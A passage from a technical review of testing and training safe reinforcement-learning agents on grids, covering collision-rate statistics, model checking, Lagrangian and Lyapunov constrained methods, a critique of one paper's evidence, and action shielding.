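where a and b are the lowest and highest possible counts and N is the number of episodes. If an agent can collide up to 100 times in an episode, then 100 clean episodes show only that it averages at most 12.2 collisions. A better argument uses the 3% bound from the table. If at most 3% of episodes contain a collision and none can contain more than 100, the average is at most 3. Even so, 100 episodes without a single collision do not confirm that the agent meets a budget of 1.

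### Variation between training runs

All of these bounds apply to one trained agent. A researcher comparing methods needs to know what a method usually produces, and changing only the random seed can turn an agent that rarely collides into one that collides often. The seed determines the network's starting weights, the random actions during exploration and often the layouts the agent encounters.

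Suppose a researcher trains five agents and tests each for 1,000 episodes. Four never collide and one collides in half of its episodes. The overall rate is 500 collisions in 5,000 episodes, or 10%. Treating all the episodes as independent gives a 95% interval of about 9.2% to 10.8%, which is too narrow because the researcher has trained only five agents. An interval computed from the five agents' own rates, with the usual t-distribution for small samples, runs from −18% to 38%. A collision rate can't be negative, so this formula suits such lopsided results badly, but the wider interval better reflects the uncertainty about the method's collision rate.

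With m training runs and n test episodes per run, the variance of the overall average is approximately

σ²(runs) ÷ m + σ²(episodes) ÷ (m × n)

where σ²(runs) is the variance between the agents' true collision rates and σ²(episodes) is the variance between episodes of the same agent. Testing each agent for longer shrinks only the part that contains n. No number of test episodes compensates for having trained too few agents.

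With few runs, it is clearer to list each agent's collision rate and count how many agents exceed an acceptable limit. The binomial bounds then apply to runs instead of episodes. If all five agents are acceptable, up to 45% of the method's runs could produce an unacceptable agent. If all 20 agents are acceptable, that upper bound falls to 14%. If one agent in five is unacceptable, as in the example, it is 66%.

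Some published tests leave out the runs that matter for measuring collisions. Leike and colleagues trained each agent with 20 random seeds and removed the worst-performing quarter of the runs, leaving 15. They say this greatly reduced the variance of their results, because A2C, one of their two algorithms, was sometimes unstable. Its policy occasionally underwent entropy collapse, meaning that it settled on nearly the same choices every time and almost stopped exploring.

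Discarding the worst runs is defensible for their purpose. Several of their environments test whether an agent that has learned to collect reward also does what its designer intended, and a run in which learning failed reveals little about that. A collision test should include the failed runs, because they may account for many of the collisions. If 4 of 20 agents collide in half of their episodes and the others never collide, the method's average rate is 10%. Removing the five worst agents reduces it to zero. Discarding runs can also raise the measured rate. If the researcher ranks runs by a reward that barely penalises collisions, the discarded agents may be the slow and careful ones.

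Discarding agents is reasonable when it is part of the method, as when an engineer trains 20 agents and deploys only the best. The engineer then has to test the chosen agent on new episodes, because its good score may be partly luck. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) selected from a much larger group of agents, trained for a simulated robot outside a grid world. It trained 260 agents with each of three algorithms and used a verification program to check all 780 for three kinds of collision and three kinds of endless loop. The program found at least one fault in 778 of them. A single bad situation was enough for an agent to fail, so this result does not show how often the agents collided. But an engineer who had trained only 20 agents would probably have found none that passed.

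### Calculating the collision probability exactly

In a small grid, a computer can calculate the collision probability without running any test episodes. Once the policy is fixed, nobody has any choices left to make, and the grid becomes a Markov chain, a system in which each state leads to the next with known probabilities. Let x(s) be the probability that an agent now in state s will collide before the episode ends. Then

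- x(s) = 1 if s is a collision
- x(s) = 0 if no collision is possible from s onwards
- x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × x(s′) for every other state, where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

This gives one linear equation per state, and a computer solves them together. The rule for x(s) = 0 is needed when an agent stays in the same safe cell forever. Without it, the equation for that state would be x(s) = x(s), which any number satisfies.

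The collision probability for the short route can be calculated by hand, working backwards from the goal. From the last of the four dangerous steps, it is 0.0125. From the step before, it is 0.0125 + 0.9875 × 0.0125, or about 0.0248. Repeating the calculation for the two earlier steps gives 0.0370 and 0.0491, so the agent collides in about 4.9% of episodes. If x is instead the expected number of collisions, and the agent continues after each one, the result is 0.05. If the test has a step limit, the computer repeats the calculation once per step. According to *RECREG* (2026), the work grows in proportion to the number of steps considered.

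This technique is called probabilistic model checking. Storm is a widely used program for it, and *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on the program. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects Storm to reinforcement learning. The tool starts from the initial state, looks up the policy's action, adds only the states to which that action can lead, and repeats this for each new state, so it never builds parts of the grid that the agent cannot reach.

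They tried the tool on Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, where the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time. After 100,000 training episodes, the agent's probability of falling into the water was 0.18. The check also showed where the danger was. The agent was certain to reach one particular cell, and if it slipped from there into a neighbouring cell, its chance of reaching the goal fell to 0.76.

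Gross and Spieker tested an agent that had to avoid two moving obstacles, where any collision ended the episode. The checker built 15,625 states, which matches the 25³ possible positions of the agent and two obstacles on a 5-by-5 grid. The probability of a collision within about 100 steps was 0.84. The calculation took 1,325 seconds (22 minutes), almost all of it spent building the Markov chain. When the agent always took its most probable action, only 625 states were reachable, and the check took 1.5 seconds and again gave 0.84. These results leave no statistical doubt that the trained agent was unsafe.

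An exact result can still be wrong for the simulator used in the test, because the checker calculates it from the model the researcher supplies. COOL-MC accepts one version of the grid for training and another for checking, and does not prove that they match. If the simulator counts the agent and an obstacle swapping cells as a collision and the model does not, the calculated collision probability will be too low. Gross and Spieker also require a policy without memory, which excludes many agents that see only part of the grid.

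The share of correct decisions a policy makes is a poor substitute for checking a safety requirement directly, because a single wrong move in the wrong cell can violate the requirement. In one of Gross's experiments, a repair step raised a policy's agreement with a set of optimal actions to 98.4% but caused the policy to violate a fuel reserve requirement it had previously met.

### How quickly exact checking becomes impossible

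Each moving obstacle multiplies the number of joint positions by the number of cells. On a 16-by-16 grid, the agent and one obstacle have 65,536 joint positions, which is manageable. Two obstacles bring the total to about 16.8 million. With the eight obstacles that Jeddi and colleagues use, the total is about 4.7 × 10²¹. Treating those obstacles as interchangeable reduces it to roughly 10¹⁷, which is still far too many to test.

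Gross and colleagues found the limit of their own equipment, a laptop with 8 GB of memory, using an agent and two obstacles:

| Grid | States with the policy fixed | Time to build the chain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 s | Solved in a further 226 s |
| 11×11 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 s | Solved in a further 314 s |
| 12×12 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 s | Failed |

On the 10-by-10 grid, fixing the policy cut the number of possible transitions between states from 119 million to 29 million. Without a fixed policy, Storm ran out of memory. A computer with more memory could handle larger models, but each additional obstacle on a 16-by-16 grid multiplies the number of states by 256.

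### Estimating the probability from simulated episodes

Statistical model checking replaces the equations with simulation. The computer plays many episodes with the fixed policy, checks each one against the safety requirement and reports the share of violations together with a margin of error. *RECREG* gives a sufficient number of episodes. For a margin of error e and confidence 1 − δ, it comes to

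ln(2/δ) ÷ (2e²)

Estimating the collision rate to within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 episodes, and estimating it to within 0.1 points takes about 1.8 million. The formula does not depend on the number of states, so the 16-by-16 grid with eight obstacles needs no more episodes than a 5-by-5 grid.

The formula requires more episodes than necessary when the only aim is to show that collisions are rare. If 299 episodes pass without a collision, the rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence, as the clean-record bound shows. *SMC-ES* (2026) uses a procedure with this type of guarantee, which either returns examples of failure or concludes with a chosen confidence that the failure probability is below a chosen limit.

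*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes how Gros and colleagues (2022) tested neural networks on a simplified version of Racetrack, a driving task in which a vehicle has to reach the goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall. The network chose the actions while a program simulated a formal model of the track. The method treats the network as a black box, so its size and design do not matter, but someone still has to write the formal model. An ordinary collision test with enough independent episodes does much the same using the simulator instead of a formal model.

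### Searching for failures

Random episodes are an inefficient way to find rare collisions. If an agent collides in one episode out of 1,000, a tester needs 1,000 episodes on average to see the first collision. Search-based testing instead uses optimisation to generate test cases that are likely to reveal faults (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026, *Gimitest*). In a grid, a test case would be a starting arrangement of the agent, the obstacles and the goal.

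Many search methods move toward arrangements in which the agent earns a low reward. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) argue in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a well-trained agent earns a high reward almost everywhere, so the reward gives the search little direction. The same problem would arise in a grid where a 12-step trip earns the same reward whether the agent passed an obstacle one cell away or five.

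In their alternative, Prior Random Testing, the tester first names the conditions most likely to cause failure, such as more holes in Frozen Lake. The method then generates new cases one variable at a time, looking for the widest gap between the values already tried and favouring the difficult end of the range. The cases need to be spread out because an agent can succeed at a difficult task and fail at an easier one. Compared with random testing, the method cut testing effort by more than 50%. The benchmarks included control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, so the reduction could be quite different on a grid with moving obstacles.

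If a search finds nothing, the tester learns little about how safe the agent is. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) criticises earlier search methods for this, because they have no proper measure of how much of the environment they have covered. The paper's method needs a model of the grid. For each state, it calculates the highest and lowest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve, then ranks the states by how much the choice of action matters there. A cell beside a trap ranks higher than a cell in the open, where every move is about equally safe. The method then looks up the agent's decisions in the highest-ranked states, fixes them in the model and recalculates the probabilities.

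With every round, the best and worst cases move closer together. If the worst case from some state is safe enough, the agent is proven safe from there, even though the tester has looked at only some of its decisions. This method combines search with exact checking, but it has the same size limit as exact checking because the computer has to calculate probabilities for the whole model. To handle larger models, Pranger and colleagues group similar states and test a few from each group, which risks missing unsafe decisions.

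*DreamTest* (2026) identifies two faults in how earlier studies counted the failures found by a search. Some relied on failures recorded during training, which the finished agent may no longer repeat, and some started the search from known failures and then counted them again. *DreamTest* therefore reruns every case with the final agent and counts only new failures. In a grid where the agent can slip, a tester should also rerun each case many times, because one collision may be due to an unlucky slip.

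A tester who has searched for collisions still has to draw episodes at random to measure how often the agent collides in normal operation. The search picks episodes for their difficulty, so 30 collisions in 1,000 of those episodes do not show a collision rate of 3%.

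## Test agents trained with a collision penalty or budget

A fixed collision penalty works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, because the experimenter only has to change the reward. Its size is hard to choose, since the agent in the short-route example changes its behaviour completely at a penalty of 80. Algorithms for collision budgets avoid this choice. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training until the collision count matches the budget. Lyapunov methods start from a policy that already meets the budget and limit every later change to the policy.

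### How the Lagrangian method sets the penalty

Given a budget d₀, the Lagrangian method trains the agent to maximise

expected reward − λ × (expected collisions − d₀)

The number λ, called the multiplier, is never negative. As long as λ stays the same, the agent's best policy is the one it would have under an ordinary penalty of λ per collision. But training also changes λ. After each batch of episodes, the program sets

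λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured collisions per episode − d₀))

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the budget and falls while the agent is under it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint.

Suppose the budget in the short-route example is 0.01 collisions per episode, the multiplier starts at 0 and η is 100. Assume the agent always finds the best route for the current multiplier and the program measures collisions exactly. The agent starts on the short route, with 0.05 expected collisions, so each update raises the multiplier by 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 4. After 20 updates the multiplier reaches 80, where the two routes score equally. If the agent takes the short route once more, the multiplier rises to 84 and the agent switches to the detour. It now has no collisions, so each update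 lowers the multiplier by 100 × 0.01 = 1, and after four updates the multiplier is back at 80. The agent then keeps repeating this cycle of one update on the short route and four on the detour.

Over a full cycle, the agent takes the short route a fifth of the time, which is the best mixture for this budget. But the cycle alternates between a policy with five times the allowed collisions and a policy with none, and the trained agent keeps whichever was current when training stopped. If a researcher trains 20 agents whose cycles are out of step and averages their collision curves, the average will be close to the budget even though about four of the agents exceed it fivefold. The researcher can recover the right mixture by saving the policies from a whole cycle and drawing one at random at the start of each episode.

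### Why training oscillates

Real agents take time to learn a new route, which makes the swings larger. If the agent in the example responds 10 updates late, the multiplier climbs to 120 before the agent leaves the short route and drops to 70 before it returns. The agent spends about 12 updates over the budget, then 50 on the detour.

Small batches make the multiplier's updates noisy. An agent on the short route completes 60% of ten-episode batches without a collision, and the multiplier falls after each of those batches even though the policy's collision rate is well over the budget.

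With a small budget, the multiplier recovers slowly from an overshoot. If the budget is 0.001, the multiplier falls by only 0.1 per update while the agent is safe, so an overshoot of 40 takes 400 updates to correct. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the agent may violate the constraint during learning if the multiplier starts too small, and may learn too slowly if it starts too large.

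*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) summarises the known results. Alternating between the best policy and the best multiplier converges in the long run, but there is no guarantee of how fast, and the policies along the way may break the limit. This is a serious drawback when a real robot has to carry out those policies to learn.

Several groups have tried to reduce the swings. PID Lagrangian methods, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020, add terms based on the current excess and on how fast the collision count is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) instead uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the agent's costs and compensates for them. The classic and PID updates are special cases of its update rule.

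Damping makes the swings smaller but gives the agent at the fork no reason to mix the two routes. Changing the objective can give it one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a quadratic penalty, which grows with the square of the excess. The method is for problems in which every state has its own multiplier, supplied by a neural network. The instability is worse in this setting because an overshoot in one state spreads to its neighbours.

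The same quadratic term also helps with a single multiplier. Suppose the agent takes the short route in a fraction q of episodes. The quantity to minimise is then

10 − 4q + λ(0.05q − 0.01) + w(0.05q − 0.01)²

where w is the weight of the quadratic penalty. At λ = 80, everything except the last term adds up to 9.2 whatever q is, and the last term is zero only at q = 0.2. The right mixture is now the agent's only best choice. Small errors in the multiplier also do less damage. With w = 500, a multiplier of 75 leads to the short route in 30% of episodes and a multiplier of 85 in 10%, whereas without the quadratic term the shares would be 100% and 0%.

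Experimenters usually combine the multiplier with a standard training algorithm. The two most common are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limit how much one update can change the policy. The combinations are called PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead restricts each update to policies that should keep the expected cost under the limit.

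Some experimenters train agents with many fixed multipliers and keep the one that works best, instead of updating the multiplier during training. This is ordinary penalty tuning, so it can't produce the 20% mixture at the fork. A report that calls its baseline "Lagrangian" should state whether the multiplier changed during training.

### The Lyapunov method

Chow and colleagues wanted the agent to stay within its budget both during and after training. The budget covers a whole episode, but the agent chooses one action at a time, so they converted the limit on the episode into a limit for each state.

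The conversion uses a Lyapunov function, an idea from control theory. Here it is a number L(s) for each state that caps how many collisions the agent may still expect from that state onwards. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- L(start) ≤ d₀
- L(s) = 0 once the episode is over
- d(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, π) × L(s′) ≤ L(s) in every other state

Here d(s) is 1 if the agent is in collision and 0 otherwise, and P(s′ | s, π) is the probability of moving to s′ under the policy π. The third condition, the local constraint, requires that d(s) plus the average cap at the next state be no more than the cap at the current state. If this holds in every state, summing over the steps of an episode shows that the expected total of d(s) is at most L(start), and therefore at most d₀.

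To build L, the method needs a baseline policy that already meets the budget. L(s) is the number of collisions the baseline would still expect from s, plus a small allowance ε for each step it would still take. The allowance is

ε = (d₀ − baseline's expected collisions) ÷ baseline's expected episode length

In the example, the detour is a safe baseline that takes 10 steps and has no collisions. A budget of 0.01 allows 0.01 ÷ 10 = 0.001 collisions per step.

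The method then picks the agent's action probabilities in each state by solving a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all sums of the unknowns with fixed weights. It minimises

Σ π(a | s) × Q(s, a)

subject to

Σ (π(a | s) − π_B(a | s)) × Q_L(s, a) ≤ ε

where π_B is the baseline, Q(s, a) is the expected remaining cost after action a, and Q_L(s, a) is the corresponding value of the Lyapunov function. The probabilities must also add up to 1. In words, the agent may depart from the baseline to save time as long as the departure uses no more than the step's allowance.

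At the fork, the short route takes 6 steps and the detour takes 10. The short route's Lyapunov value is 0.05 + 6 × 0.001 = 0.056, and the detour's is 10 × 0.001 = 0.010. If the agent takes the short route with probability q, the constraint is q × (0.056 − 0.010) ≤ 0.001, so q can be at most 2.2%.

This is far below the ideal 20%, but the new policy becomes the baseline for the next round. In this example, each round closes about 11% of the remaining gap. After 20 rounds the agent takes the short route in 18% of episodes, without ever having exceeded the budget. The Lagrangian agent, by contrast, was at five times the budget for its first 20 updates.

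Progress is slow because the method spreads the allowance evenly over the trip, and nine of the detour's ten steps involve no decision. If the whole 0.01 went to the fork, the constraint would be 0.05q ≤ 0.01 and the agent could use the ideal mixture at once. But in an unfamiliar grid, nobody knows in advance which cells should get the allowance. Chow and colleagues show that maximising the total allowance would put all of it on the state the baseline is least likely to visit.

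The method needs a safe baseline policy to start from. If the baseline were the short route, the allowance would be (0.01 − 0.05) ÷ 6, or about −0.007. Every step would then have to be safer than the baseline's, which is impossible in a cell where the baseline already makes the safest move. Chow and colleagues suggest using the policy with the fewest expected collisions as the baseline. This policy is easy to compute when the grid's probabilities are known, but otherwise the agent may have to collide many times to find it.

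Their algorithm, safe DQN (SDQN), uses neural networks to estimate these quantities in grids it has to learn by trial and error. DQN, or deep Q-network, is a standard algorithm that learns how good each action is in each state. SDQN adds one network to estimate future collisions and another to estimate the remaining steps, so its safety depends on the accuracy of these networks. If the collision network estimated the short route's risk at 0.025 instead of 0.05, the agent could take that route in 40% of episodes, which would result in twice the allowed collisions.

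### The first grid tests of the Lyapunov method

Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on a 25-by-25 grid with static obstacles that the agent can pass through. In the normal setting, obstacles fill 30% of the cells, the agent slips on 5% of moves, the collision budget is 5 and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1,000. The agent starts in one corner and the goal is in a random cell on the opposite side, so the shortest route averages 36 steps. An agent that ignored the obstacles would hit roughly 11, so it must steer around some to stay within the budget.

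In the first set of experiments, the algorithms knew the grid's transition probabilities. Chow and colleagues raised the obstacle density from 0 to 50% and averaged the results over 20 trials. Safe policy iteration, which repeats the rounds described above, stayed within the budget and performed well at every density. Safe value iteration also stayed within the budget, but its performance fell as obstacles became more common. The Lagrangian method came close to the best possible return in most settings but began to exceed the budget in crowded grids.

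Simpler methods that divide the budget in advance remained safe but hardly improved on the cautious baseline. One limits the expected collisions at each step to the total budget divided by the maximum number of steps in an episode. With a budget of 5 collisions and a maximum of 200 steps, the limit is 0.025 expected collisions per step. Deliberately stepping onto an obstacle carries a collision risk of about 95%, so the agent can almost never do it, even though the total budget would allow it to cross several obstacles.

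When the probabilities are known, a single large linear programme can find the exact optimum. Its unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state, so a 25-by-25 grid with four actions has 2,500 of them. Chow and colleagues report that solving the linear programme on a 60-by-60 grid took more than 9,500 seconds, compared with about 1,500 for safe policy iteration. Calculating the optimum once is probably worthwhile when testing a learning method on a small static grid, because it shows how much return the method gives up to stay safe.

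In the second set of experiments, the agents had to learn the grid. They received either their own position or a picture of the whole map, with a budget of 1 or 5. SDQN reached a good return in all four settings, close to ordinary DQN's in some of them. The Lagrangian agents often had lower returns and violated the constraint more during training. Chow and colleagues chose the multiplier for this comparison by trying many fixed values (grid search). They also tried a multiplier that changed during training and found similar or worse behaviour.

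They made the learning tasks harder by starting from a randomised baseline, so the theoretical guarantee did not apply at first. Once SDQN had found a safe policy, all later policies stayed safe. This is good evidence for the method's update rule, but not that an agent can learn an unknown grid without exceeding its budget.

A later test was less favourable to the Lyapunov-based approach. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) compares a Lyapunov-based agent with a new method on a 12-by-12 grid, using 20 random seeds. Each cell has a 30% chance of being a pit, and the limit allows about two pits per trip. The new method kept to the limit better but earned a somewhat lower return. The paper proposes the new method, so the comparison may favour it, but the results show that a guarantee based on exact values can weaken once an agent has to estimate them.

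### Adding memory and uncertainty estimates

Jeddi and colleagues added two components to SDQN to remove the need for a safe starting policy and to make the method work when the agent sees only part of the grid.

The first gives the agent memory. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, reads the observations, actions, costs and collisions from the episode so far. It weighs earlier steps by their relevance to the current one and passes a summary to the rest of the system.

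The second component is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all predict the same thing. Here they predict the probability of a constraint violation over the next few steps. Each network trains on a different random sample of the data, and the program also switches off random units in the networks. When the resulting predictions disagree, the system treats the outcome of the action as uncertain. The agent then carries out the actions with the lowest value of

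λₑ × (average predicted probability) + λᵥ × (standard deviation of the predictions)

where λₑ and λᵥ are weights that the researchers choose. This λₑ has nothing to do with the Lagrangian multiplier.

They compared the full method with SDQN, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian in two tests. Both tests used the slips and passable obstacles described earlier and gave a reward of 1,000 for reaching the goal. In the static test, they also varied the share of obstacles, using a budget of 5 and a picture of the map as input.

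| | Static test | Dynamic test |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Fixed, at several densities | Eight, each moving to a random neighbouring cell at every step |
| Agent's input | Its position or a picture of the whole map | A window of 5 by 8 cells on a 16-by-16 grid |
| Budget | 1 or 5 | 10 |
| Full method | Within budget from the first episodes | Learns a safe policy |
| SDQN | Within budget only at the end of training | Within budget only at the end of training |
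| PPO-Lagrangian | Safe at almost all densities in one comparison, unsafe in the other | Never safe |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Never safe | Never safe |

The full method also earned higher returns than SDQN, especially in static grids with more than 30% obstacles. On these results, it is safer and earns more reward than every alternative, but the evidence is weak in several places.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

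Jeddi and colleagues present their results as curves but do not state how many training runs each curve represents. If each curve shows only one run, a difference between two curves could be due to the random seed. They also claim greater safety at deployment, but they report only results recorded during training, with no separate test of the finished agents.

The paper makes conflicting claims about PPO-Lagrangian. In the experiment that varies obstacle density, with image input and a budget of 5, it reports that PPO-Lagrangian satisfies the constraint at almost every density. In the experiment that compares budgets and inputs, including that same combination, it reports that the Lagrangian methods cannot achieve a safe policy. Both claims could be true if the second experiment used one of the few densities at which PPO-Lagrangian failed, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

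The Lagrangian baselines may also have been weak. Jeddi and colleagues chose the multiplier by grid search, which suggests it stayed fixed during each run. PPO and TRPO learn only from recent episodes, while SDQN stores old episodes and reuses them, so comparing the methods by number of episodes favours SDQN and the method built on it.

No experiment separates the effect of memory from that of the ensemble. The researchers would have needed an ablation, a test that removes one component at a time. This would have added two agents, one with SDQN and memory and the other with SDQN and the ensemble.

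An ablation would be especially informative in the static test, where Jeddi and colleagues attribute most of the gain in return to memory. An agent that sees the whole map, including its own position, has all the information it needs to choose the next move, so remembering earlier steps shouldn't improve its best policy. The transformer might still speed up learning because it is a larger network, or the gain might come from the different way the agent explores.

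The printed weight on uncertainty has the wrong sign for a cautious agent. Jeddi and colleagues set λᵥ to −2,000, and the agent picks the action with the lowest score, so it favors actions with greater uncertainty. Suppose two actions both have an average predicted violation probability of 0.10, but the standard deviation across the networks is 0.01 for the first and 0.10 for the second. The uncertainty term is then −20 for the first action and −200 for the second, so the agent picks the second, more uncertain action.

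This may be a misprint, but it may also be deliberate, because Jeddi and colleagues say they chose a relatively small value so that the agent could explore and earn higher rewards early in training. They consider this safe because they believe SDQN already guarantees safety during exploration. But SDQN guarantees this only if it starts with a safe policy, which is the requirement they wanted to remove, and their published algorithm lists no such policy among its inputs.

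In that algorithm, the agent also takes the action chosen with the ensemble, while SDQN updates its own policy in parallel. The Lyapunov constraint applies to SDQN's policy, so it does not directly limit collisions during exploration. The formula for choosing actions has no term for reaching the goal, so an agent that followed it literally with a positive λᵥ could stay in a safe corner. This makes the high early rewards hard to explain from the printed description.

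Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2023) later published a journal article with a similar title, *Memory-Augmented Lyapunov-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The criticisms here concern the 2021 paper.

### How demanding is a budget of ten?

The dynamic test changes several conditions at once and also sets a very loose budget of 10 collisions per trip. That many collisions would be disastrous for most robots, and in this grid the agent may stay within the budget without avoiding anything.

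If the eight obstacles are spread evenly over the 256 cells, an agent that ignores them shares its cell with an average of 8 ÷ 256 = 0.031 obstacles per step. The longest direct trip on a 16-by-16 grid, from corner to opposite corner, takes 30 steps. On that trip, the agent would average about 0.9 collisions, or about 1.2 if swapping cells with an obstacle also counts, which is roughly a tenth of the 10-collision budget. Without counting swaps, it would have to wander for 320 steps to average 10 collisions.

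This makes the reported failures puzzling. The static test used 100-step episodes. If the dynamic test did too, even an agent that moved at random for the whole episode would average about 3 collisions. Yet the Lagrangian agents never met the budget, and SDQN met it only at the end of training. The episodes may have been much longer, the obstacles may have stayed near the agent's path, or the program may have counted collisions differently. Jeddi and colleagues give no step limit or collision rule for this test that would settle this.

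An experimenter can catch this problem before training by running an agent that takes the shortest route and ignores every obstacle. If that agent stays within the budget, a learning agent can too without learning to avoid obstacles, so the budget should be lower.

Jeddi and colleagues also present pictures of the transformer's attention weights as evidence that memory helps. The weights show how strongly the network responds to each action. In one picture, the goal is outside the agent's window and the action leading towards it has a large weight. They conclude that memory guides the agent to the goal. But if the goal is in the same place in every episode, the agent can learn the direction during training and needs no memory of the current episode. Another action with a large weight in the same picture leads straight into a collision, so a large weight doesn't mean that the agent favours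 the action.

### Do later comparisons agree?

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the most relevant recent comparison. It tests PPO-Lagrangian and CPO against PPO with a shield, which blocks unsafe actions. The tests use grid tasks such as Bridge Crossing and Colour Bomb, and a media-streaming task that has no grid. The two budget methods seemed to struggle with small cost limits, so the researchers raised the limit to 0.5. They averaged three runs per method instead of their usual ten.

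Even with the looser limit, both budget methods failed to converge within a million steps in both versions of Bridge Crossing and in the second versions of Colour Bomb and the streaming task. In the simpler versions of Colour Bomb and the streaming task, CPO reached the best policy roughly within the limit, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian failed to converge there too. The researchers think this is probably because its multiplier adjusts too slowly. That is consistent with the short-route example, where small budgets slow the multiplier's recovery.

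These results support Jeddi and colleagues' claim that PPO-Lagrangian is unreliable on grids. CPO's partial success suggests that the problem comes more from the multiplier than from using a budget. The comparison includes neither SDQN nor Jeddi and colleagues' method, so it can't confirm that Lyapunov methods do better. It also has only three runs, too few to estimate reliably how often each method fails.

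Outside grids, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports a different pattern over five runs. In several control tasks, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian often earned higher returns than the shielded agents but still had a noticeable probability of violating safety constraints. This can happen even when the algorithm works as intended, because a budget limits only the average. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) makes the same objection for small flying robots. A budget for the whole flight can still permit a brief violation at one point on the path, which may mean a crash if the robot is flying past an obstacle.

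## Test agents whose unsafe actions are blocked

A shield acts on single moves, unlike a collision budget. It blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a collision according to its model of the grid. When the agent sees the whole grid, a program can compute the shield before training begins.

### Compute the safe states

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat the computation as a game. The agent chooses its actions, and an opponent chooses everything the agent does not control, such as where the obstacles go. A state is safe if the agent can avoid collisions from there forever, whatever the opponent does. The program finds the safe states by elimination:

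1. Start with every state that is not a collision.
2. Remove each state in which every action might cause a collision or lead outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

If W₀ is the set of collision-free states, each round computes

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s in Wᵢ : some action a keeps every possible next state in Wᵢ}

The shield then allows an action only if every possible next state, however unlikely, lies in the final set.

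One example is a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 and closed at both ends, with a side bay off cell 3. An obstacle starts in cell 4 and moves one cell left per step until it reaches cell 1, where it stays. It never enters the bay. The agent may stay put or move one cell per step. The agent and the obstacle move at the same time, and swapping cells counts as a collision. There are 20 combinations of positions, 4 of which are collisions.

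| Agent's cell | Obstacle in cell 1 | Obstacle in cell 2 | Obstacle in cell 3 | Obstacle in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collision | Out in round 1 | Out in round 2 | Out in round 3 |
| 2 | Safe | Collision | Out in round 2 | Out in round 3 |
| 3 | Safe | Safe | Collision | Safe, but only by entering the bay |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Collision |
| Bay | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Round 1 removes the state with the agent in cell 1 and the obstacle in cell 2. If the agent stays, the obstacle runs into it, and if the agent moves right, they swap cells. Round 2 removes the two states from which the agent can at best reach that one, and round 3 removes two more. Round 4 removes none, so 11 of the 16 collision-free states are safe.

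When the agent is in cell 3 and the obstacle is in cell 4, the shield allows only the move into the bay. Moving left would lead to an unavoidable collision on the third step, but a check that looked only two steps ahead would allow it.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a violation. In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, so the shield also had to track how long the robot had been on a bomb. Computing this shield took 2 seconds. Computing the shield for a 15-by-9 grid with an opponent circling the centre took 0.6 seconds.

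### Mask an action or replace it

A shield can mask unsafe actions, removing them from the agent's options before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) adds projection, which executes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and "up", "down", "left" and "right" don't have an obvious one.

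In the corridor, with the agent in cell 3 and the obstacle in cell 4, masking lets the agent move only into the bay. With replacement, the agent may choose left, but the shield moves it into the bay instead. Both methods prevent the same collisions. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds its replacement shield by picking one of the actions that the masking shield allows.

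Masking requires a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. Replacement works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training, but the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from a replaced action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the action the agent proposed or giving it the reward for the action that replaced it. If an agent in cell 3 gets credit for "left" every time the shield moves it into the bay, it has no reason to stop choosing left. Punishment discourages such choices but may not eliminate them, so the shield has to stay on after training under either rule.

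The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. On the 15-by-9 grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best path. Agents that submitted one action or received punishments learned worse routes.

Krasowski and colleagues found the opposite about punishment when they trained agents to stabilise a simulated quadrotor, a small flying robot. Agents penalised for each intervention earned the highest rewards and needed the fewest interventions. Replacing unsafe actions also worked better on average than masking them in these tests, but masked agents did better in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023). Both comparisons used continuous control tasks, so they don't show which design works better on a grid.

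### What moving obstacles do to a shield

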